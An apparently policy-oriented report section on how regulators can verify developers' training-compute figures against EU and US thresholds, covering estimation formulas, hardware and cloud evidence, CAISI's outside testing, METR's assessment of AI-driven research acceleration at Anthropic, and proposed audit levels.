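Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. It never reaches 100%, because chips spend some time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the total is 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000, or about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is just over the American threshold.

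Utilisation is usually the hardest of the four facts for outsiders to learn. It typically falls between 20% and 60% for language models. The same run would come to about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and about 1.6 × 10^26 at 60%, so someone who knew exactly how many chips the company used, and for how long, still couldn't tell whether the run had crossed the threshold.

A checker also needs to know which number format the training run used. Chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so using the 16-bit peak speed for an 8-bit run would halve the estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends counting every operation equally regardless of precision, and the Commission does the same.

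Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design, which companies guard more closely than their chip counts. However, it can't distinguish training from other work that the same chips did.

### The error that the Commission allows

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains both formulas. Developers may use either, or any other method, as long as they believe the true amount is within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers often have to make the estimate before training ends. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

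A 30% error would not change the classification of the 200-billion-parameter model. Its true figure would lie between about 1.7 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one. For the 50,000-chip run, the range is 7.3 × 10^25 to 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, so the true figure could fall on either side of the American threshold of 10^26. The 30% margin is an EU rule, but a company estimating its compute for California faces the same uncertainties. If utilisation was 38% rather than 40%, the run comes to about 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the model does not count as a frontier model there.

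With a 30% margin of error, a reported figure shows whether a model is above the 10^26 threshold only if the figure is below about 7.7 × 10^25 or above about 1.43 × 10^26. For the EU threshold of 10^25, the equivalent figures are 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. A regulator with few staff could ask for full workings only from companies that report a figure between these limits, provided it had another way to catch figures that are simply false.

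### What a developer has to count

The European Commission expects developers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples on each side:

| Counts toward the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All training that adjusts the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model |
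| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the developer then discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Training separate models that teach or grade this one |
| | Research that improved the model only through what staff learned from it |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for use in training. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for its main training run and 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, of which it keeps the best tenth. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the model is above the EU threshold. If the developer mistakenly counted only the compute for the data it kept, it would get 9.2 × 10^24 and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

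Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving synthetic data generation out of the compute count, because an auditor can't easily tell which items in a dataset came from a model, or from which model. They acknowledged that Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the count. The Commission's rule follows the Act, but it is harder to check than their recommendation, because even perfect records of the main training run wouldn't show the computing used to produce the data.

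It is unclear whether the American state laws count synthetic data, so a company selling the same model in Europe and California might need two totals. There is little other guidance on how to count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two earlier sets of public guidelines, one from the Frontier Model Forum and a draft from the Commission.

### Comparing the two estimates

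Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require two estimates of training compute for every model, one based on the model's size and the number of training tokens, and the other on the number of chips and the training time. A company that wanted to understate its compute would then have to invent figures for all four that were consistent with each other. The two methods give similar results when all the facts are available, and differ by at most about a factor of two when someone has to guess a few of them.

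Suppose the two examples described the same model, with an estimate of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model and 1.04 × 10^26 from the hardware. The second is more than four times the first. The reason could be innocent, for example if the chips also ran experiments or served customers during those 60 days, or the developer could have left a stage of training out of the token count. A regulator would have good grounds to ask which, and the answer would decide whether the model was a frontier model in California.

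Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller gaps would justify questions but not an accusation. They also concede that comparing a company's own figures with one another can't detect false figures that are consistent. A regulator needs evidence from elsewhere to detect those.

### How much companies publish

Most leading developers publish too little for an outsider to use either formula. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Training compute was among the subjects they were most secretive about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect harder questions, since the 2025 index replaced 55 of them and made others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. For example,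 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a training compute figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025.

Thirty-four of the questions concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. IBM scored all 34 points. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored three or fewer, and Midjourney and Mistral scored none. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed who supplied their computing power, the only one of the 34 questions that a large majority answered.

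OpenAI scored zero on all nine questions about compute in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers its o3 model. The company did not disclose the number of operations, the number or type of chips, the length of the training run or the energy used. The formula based on the model can't be used either, because it requires the model's size. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney all scored zero for basic information about the model, which includes its size, in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

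Even a company with full marks on the Index might not reveal whether its model exceeds the legal compute threshold. The Index asks for compute to one significant figure, so "1 × 10^26" could mean anything from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26.

The Index measures only what companies tell the public. European regulators can demand the compute figure, so they may know it even when a company scores low. A low score matters more for journalists, researchers and corporate customers, and for US state officials, whose powers are more limited.

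### Evidence that could confirm a figure

Several kinds of records bear on a company's training compute, and the developer doesn't hold all of them.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | The developer | How many chips ran, for how long and at what utilisation | Whether the logs are genuine and complete |
| Cloud bills and usage records | The cloud company | The most compute that a customer could have used there | Exactly what the chips calculated, or what the customer did elsewhere |
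| Chip purchases | Chipmakers, sellers and buyers | Who owns enough chips to train a large model | Whether the owner did so |
| Power use | Electricity suppliers and data-centre operators | That a large cluster ran steadily for weeks | Whether it was training an AI model |
| Outside estimates | Research groups such as Epoch AI | A rough figure for a model the public knows about | An exact figure, or anything about a secret model |
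| Records kept by the chips | The chips' owner, in a form meant to resist tampering | How many operations each chip performed | Which model the operations trained, unless other records link them |

#### Training logs

The logs are the most detailed evidence and the only kind that can supply every figure in the hardware formula, but they are enormous. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for each chip. Failures barely affect the total, since frequent breakdowns while Meta trained Llama 3 cut utilisation by only an estimated 1%. But averages give an inspector fewer details to compare with other evidence.

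#### Cloud records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, which track usage for billing. For the 50,000-chip run, the bill would show 72 million chip-hours. Running at peak speed throughout, the chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The bill therefore sets an upper limit on the run's compute, but it doesn't prove that the run passed 10^26 FLOP, because that depends on how close the chips came to their peak speed.

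A regulator can use a cloud bill more reliably to rule out a large training run than to prove that one took place. A customer that used 25 million chip-hours could not have exceeded 9 × 10^25 FLOP even if every chip ran at peak speed, so the regulator would not need to see its model or logs. The regulator would still have to know that the customer used no other chips, whether its own or another cloud company's.

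Cloud companies can also tell, to some extent, what their chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software trained to recognise AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. This was under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers trying to mislead it.

A cloud company's records are less independent when the company is closely tied to the developer, as with Google, which both develops models and runs a cloud business. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives the European Commission access to cloud records, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily request records from their cloud companies and submit them as proof. This would suit a company that wanted to support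 its claim that a model is below the threshold.

#### Chip purchases and power use

Chip purchases can show governments which companies to ask about training compute. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation could pass 10^26 FLOP in a little over eight days. The purchase doesn't show how Meta used the chips, which can also run finished models for customers.

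Purchase records can sometimes rule out that a company has trained a model above a compute threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, a cluster of that size would need nearly four years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues report that training runs are unlikely to last longer than one year. But it could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under five months, so a record showing that a company had bought only that many chips could rule out a model above California's threshold but not one above the EU's.

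Power use provides a similar check on a cluster's size. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts. An electricity supplier that saw a data centre draw a steady 70 megawatts for two months could infer that about 50,000 chips were running. Infrared imaging can also reveal undeclared data centres, because they give off so much heat. But a climate simulation can look much like AI training from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training, and regulators would need one before basing a decision on power monitoring.

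#### Outside estimates

Epoch AI and similar groups estimate training compute from whatever a company has published, such as the size of its model or its cluster. Their estimates can be the only figures available, as with GPT-4.5, but they are often too rough to settle a legal question. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, as of July 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough guide to what counts as general-purpose, but couldn't tell whether another 126 were above it.

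A regulator could also estimate training compute from a model's performance. More compute generally produces better results, so a model that does unusually well for its reported compute deserves a closer look. But an honest developer with an efficient training method would look suspicious too, so a regulator could use performance as a reason to ask for records, but not as a substitute for them.

#### Records kept by the chips

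Chips could in principle count their own operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Engineers have proposed stronger versions, including a second processor that would sit in a sealed case with the AI chip, monitor its work and produce records that inspectors could trust. No working prototype of these stronger versions exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

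A count of operations wouldn't show which model those operations trained. One proposal is for the company to save copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector could then pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matched the later copy. This would link a declared training run to a particular model, but researchers haven't yet shown how to do it both securely and efficiently.

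Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a simpler idea for finding undeclared runs. An auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was calculating.

### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

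The United States tried to collect some of this evidence through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about planned training runs above 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of their safety tests.

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second to report its existence and location. Cloud companies had to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and report the training to the Commerce Department. For a large run in an American data centre, officials could therefore have compared the developer's report with information from the data centre's owner. The California, New York and Illinois laws do not provide for such a comparison.

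The cluster threshold was high, though, at about 100,000 chips of the speed in the earlier example. The first cluster to reach that many H100s, built by xAI in Memphis, did so only in July 2024, so data-centre reports would have helped officials check only the very largest sites. Belfield, writing while the order was in force, wanted the government to go further over time, with regular usage reports from the largest data centres and eventually inspections.

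President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the order showed compute reporting, including by cloud companies, to be administratively workable, but that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if a company wanted to mislead. Even the finding that reporting was workable rests on little experience. The order lasted less than 15 months, and Grok 3, the first released model known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, came out the month after it ended.

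### Which hardware checks are ready

When *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* came out in April 2026, the EU, the US and the UK depended on self-reported compute figures, and none could independently confirm that a company had disclosed all its relevant training runs. The European Commission can now demand the figures, but developers still supply them.

The paper rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. These are the ones most relevant to checking a declaration:

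| Rating | Checks |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; recognising AI training in a cooperative data centre; rough monitoring of power use; customs data on chip sales; physical inspection |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Identity checks on large cloud customers; a register of advanced chips; software that confirms a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Counters on the chips that resist tampering; proof that a given training run produced a given model |
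| Speculative | Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it can start |

The ratings come from published literature, and where sources disagreed the paper used the more cautious rating. All the checks in the top row use existing records or ordinary inspections, so a government could start with those to confirm a company's figure, without waiting for new chips. It would mainly need the legal power to obtain the records and staff who could interpret them.

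The less developed checks matter more where there is less trust, as in a treaty between rival countries, where neither side would accept the other's cloud bills as proof. Even then, the chips wouldn't have to be tamper-proof. The paper compares the problem to nuclear inspections, which aim to ensure that cheating leaves evidence.

Some of these checks would burden people who have done nothing wrong. Detailed usage records can reveal a company's plans to anyone who obtains them, and cloud customers expect confidentiality. Countries that import their chips would object strongly to hardware that a foreign government could switch off. A counter that only records the number of operations should be easier to accept, and it is enough to check a declared figure.

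### Why a correct figure is not enough

A regulator could confirm a company's training compute exactly and still misjudge the model, because compute can understate what a model can do. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, 90–99% of all training compute went to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. More pre-training compute reliably produced a stronger model. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, the link between pre-training compute and capability has since weakened as developers rely more on other methods, including further training in reasoning.

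Models also improve after training when they get more time to reason about a question or tools such as a web browser, neither of which changes their training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the paper on hardware checks, concludes that compute thresholds still help identify models that deserve attention but aren't sufficient on their own.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed stronger than GPT-4.5 but fell below the American threshold, and better compute records would not have changed that. A capability test could catch such a model because it measures what the model does with the tools and reasoning time that users will give it. Compute records are still valuable because they can give a regulator months of warning before there is a finished model to test. Once the model exists, someone has to test it directly, and cloud bills and chip counters can't substitute for access to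 it.

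## Outside testing and audits of companies' assessments

Anyone with suitable hardware can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, did this with two Chinese models in 2026 and estimated how far each was behind the leading American models. A model that a company keeps to itself is much harder to test, because outsiders need the company's permission, which can come with conditions.

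### Measuring how far a released model is behind

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

The second model was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

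CAISI combines scores from many benchmarks with a method adapted from school exams, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. It then finds the ability score for each model, and the difficulty score for each task, that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the two scores:

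chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty should solve it half the time. CAISI converts ability into points on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI then compares these scores with models' release dates to express the gap in months.

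This method combines benchmarks, which the Frontier Model Forum's definition doesn't explain how to do. Both Chinese models were less than a year behind, so both count as frontier models under the definition Brundage and colleagues use, and very probably under the Forum's. CAISI could establish this without a declaration from either company. It did not measure training compute, though, so its results don't show whether either model passes the 10^26 threshold in the state laws.

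The result depends partly on which tests CAISI includes and how much weight it gives them. In the DeepSeek evaluation it gave equal weight to five fields. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Can developers see the questions? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
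| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

On software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. This may be because a model can pick up the answers to public questions from its training data. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on the public hacking test, so DeepSeek's choice of which benchmarks to report probably explains some of the difference too. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't select the ones that made a Chinese model look weak. However, nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench to check the result.

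Outside testing can also supply results that a developer leaves out. Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. A government could not have used Z.ai's published results to tell whether the model met a capability threshold based on hacking.

A careless tester can make a model look weaker than it is. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI didn't use the prompt that Z.ai recommended. To check its set-up, CAISI first reproduced some of the scores that the two developers had reported on public tests.

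### Why the same approach fails for internal models

CAISI downloaded both Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, so neither company could refuse the test or substitute a weaker version. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, it used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with some safeguards turned off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so CAISI apparently needed the developers' help even to measure models already in use outside the companies.

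Outsiders may not even know that an internal model exists to be tested. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had barely changed apart from one jump, but the internal models rule that out.

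CAISI gets access to some unreleased models through agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements provide for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to test them. They are voluntary, so a developer that had decided a model was not major, or not a frontier model, could choose not to offer it.

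CAISI can publish its findings about open-weight models more freely because it doesn't depend on the developer for access. It released full reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 that included scores for American models. By contrast, OpenAI's own system card included CAISI's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on hacking tasks for tens of hours. A developer that controls both access and publication can leave out an inconvenient result, although there is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

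### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside check of a frontier developer so far covered the whole company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, the non-profit that had tested GPT-4.5, studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If it was, dangerous capabilities could appear sooner than regulators or the company expected.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

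METR based its main calculation on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast Anthropic's best score had risen before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

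Drawing on the index and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

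The public can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

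In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risk that METR was worried about. That is a good reason to hide the methods, but it less clearly justifies hiding so much of the evidence about how large the speed-up is. Because that evidence is redacted, outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic could have published it without revealing the methods.

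### How far below two?

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators (early signs of a change in pace) implied a factor of 1.97.

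METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The company's sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could just as easily have assumed the figure was 1.2 and would not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

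A statement that a model is below a compute threshold would have the same problem. A developer that reported only "less than 10^26 FLOP" could mean 2 × 10^25 or 9.9 × 10^25. A regulator would need the figure and its margin of error to know which models to look at more closely.

### Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold. A week earlier, the prospectus had said only that Anthropic might "imminently" meet it.

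Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company can meet this threshold in two ways under Anthropic's policy. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic did not think it was close to having. The other is to observe or expect progress at twice the normal pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

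Anthropic made the decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in its current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

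A threshold that counts expected progress makes sense for safety because benchmarks measure finished models, and by the time they show faster progress, the research that caused it is months old. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test scores. Zinner notes that the filing didn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, and METR was not allowed to publish the forecasts it had seen.

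Anthropic's announcement is some evidence that a company will disclose an unwelcome fact about itself. Anthropic declared early, when it could have pointed to the uncertainty in the data and waited. OpenAI had also declared early when it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra.

However, Anthropic was under pressure to say something. METR had just published its estimate of a doubling, and Ajeya Cotra, who works there, had said publicly that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold. Companies can also be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. It is impossible to tell whether Anthropic would have made the same decision without METR or the share sale.

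Anthropic also said little about what would change. Its policy calls for detailed records of critical AI development work, more ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. But the company said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications, and leaving them undecided would have made the declaration easier to make.

### Four levels of audit

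METR's findings came from a negotiated arrangement with one company. Brundage and colleagues want outside checks to become routine. In their January 2026 proposal, independent auditors would see confidential information, verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

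An auditor might need to interview staff and have access to a model's internals, training processes, minutes of decisions, and records of how the company divides its computing power. At higher levels, the auditor needs more access and relies less on the company's word. The table's last column applies the levels to a company's claim about whether a model is a frontier model.

| Level | Readiness | What the auditor relies on | What it could confirm |
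|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Largely what the company provides, usually about one system | That a model passes a capability threshold |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies | More confidential evidence, from across the company | That a model is below a compute threshold, if the records are genuine |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions about the company | The same, with less dependence on the company's honesty |
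| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | That the company has not falsified its records or hidden a model |

Testers need less access to confirm that a model is a frontier model than to confirm that it isn't. A few days of testing can show that a model outscores every model that has been widely deployed for a year. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model is not at the frontier, because the tester may have set the model up badly or the company may have supplied a less capable version.

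Suppose a company called Elm states that its only large model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. At AAL-1, an auditor could check Elm's arithmetic using figures Elm provided. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the total with usage records for all of Elm's chips, and might find that engineers had forgotten to count a stage of fine-tuning or that another team was training a larger model. If Elm had rented a second cluster and kept it out of its records, only an AAL-4 audit could be expected to discover it.

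AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level that could adequately support a company's statement that a model is below the threshold. It would catch honest mistakes and careless omissions, which are probably more common than elaborate fraud. METR's access at Anthropic was already closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 because it covered unreleased models and compute across the company, although METR used it to answer a different question.

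Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Elm's certificate, for example, would lapse if the company trained the model further, because another 2 × 10^25 operations would bring the total to the American threshold.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties to the company and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the firms that audit American companies' accounts. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations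 that could carry out these audits, so they have both experience of the work and a stake in the idea.

### Objections to relying on auditors

#### The company pays, or chooses

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. The experts American food companies choose to judge their ingredients have a similar incentive.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that money is only one source of conflicts of interest. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant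 with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take back any power METR has over it.

METR's record since then answers part of this criticism, because social ties evidently didn't prevent it from disagreeing with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published a finding that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

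Companies still have power over outside reviewers because they can choose them. Anthropic invited METR in, and a company that disliked such findings could choose a different reviewer next time. Illinois's audit law also lets the developer choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One option would be for every large developer to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the auditors.

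#### There are too few auditors

The full audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. The few hundred people who now evaluate frontier AI independently couldn't do such audits well for every developer every year.

Checking whether a model is a frontier model would take much less work. METR's assessment took 2.5 people 11 weeks, so ten assessments of that size would occupy about six people for a year. Confirming a compute figure should usually be easier than explaining why a company's research has sped up. Regulators could start with these narrow checks while the profession grows. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation system, and teams drawn from several organisations when no single one has all the necessary skills.

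#### Secrets could leak

Outside evaluators are tempting targets for hackers and foreign governments because they may hold confidential information from several companies. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

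Companies can limit the danger by keeping the most sensitive material on their own premises and showing it to only part of the audit team. Anthropic now does something similar. Since October, six METR employees have used Anthropic's equipment and office space and had roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. McCandlish described this as separate from the study of acceleration. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval and can publicly dispute redactions, which the company has promised to define narrowly. METR has no access to customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

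The ban on seeing a model's design could hinder compute checks, because an auditor may need to know how many parameters the model uses for each token. The auditor could instead use the hardware formula, which doesn't depend on the model's design.

Concern about secrets can also become a way to control the published findings. Reuters reported (via NDTV) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. Evaluators with less access than METR have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly. A regulator that only wants to know whether a model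 passes a threshold could accept this if the auditor could tell it the compute total in confidence.

#### Audits may only check paperwork

An auditor can confirm that a company has a policy, held the right meetings and signed the right forms without learning whether the company's assessment was correct. The FAA had this problem when it certified the 737 MAX following the established process.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and measures instead of approving the company's. For example, Anthropic had supported its conclusion with a survey of how staff used its models. In its May review, METR examined how many people had answered, how the questions were worded and whether such surveys are reliable. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

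The better way to audit a company's list of frontier models is to start from its largest training runs and strongest internal test results, then ask why any model is missing from the list. An auditor that only checked paperwork would start from the list and confirm that each model on it had the required report. Laws can require the more thorough approach, which Illinois's audit duty allows but doesn't require.

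### Federally funded research centres as assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a different kind of outside assessor for the executive order under which the NSA designates models. The group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, because no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake.

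The Federation recommends that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These are private non-profits that work mainly for the government. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by the MITRE Corporation. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

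Using the centres would answer two of the objections to private auditors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The Federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money but considers this manageable, since the centres already work for the Defense Department.

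The centres would be less independent of the government than of developers. The Defense Department would be paying for a second opinion on the decisions of the NSA, one of its own agencies. The department is also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so Anthropic might not regard an assessor funded by the department as neutral. Publishing a summary of each assessor's disagreements with the NSA would make it easier to see whether the arrangement worked.

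The Federation also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive early access to covered models. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, and the institute would first consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. A power company could then see whether it qualified, and outsiders could ask why a similar company had been left out.

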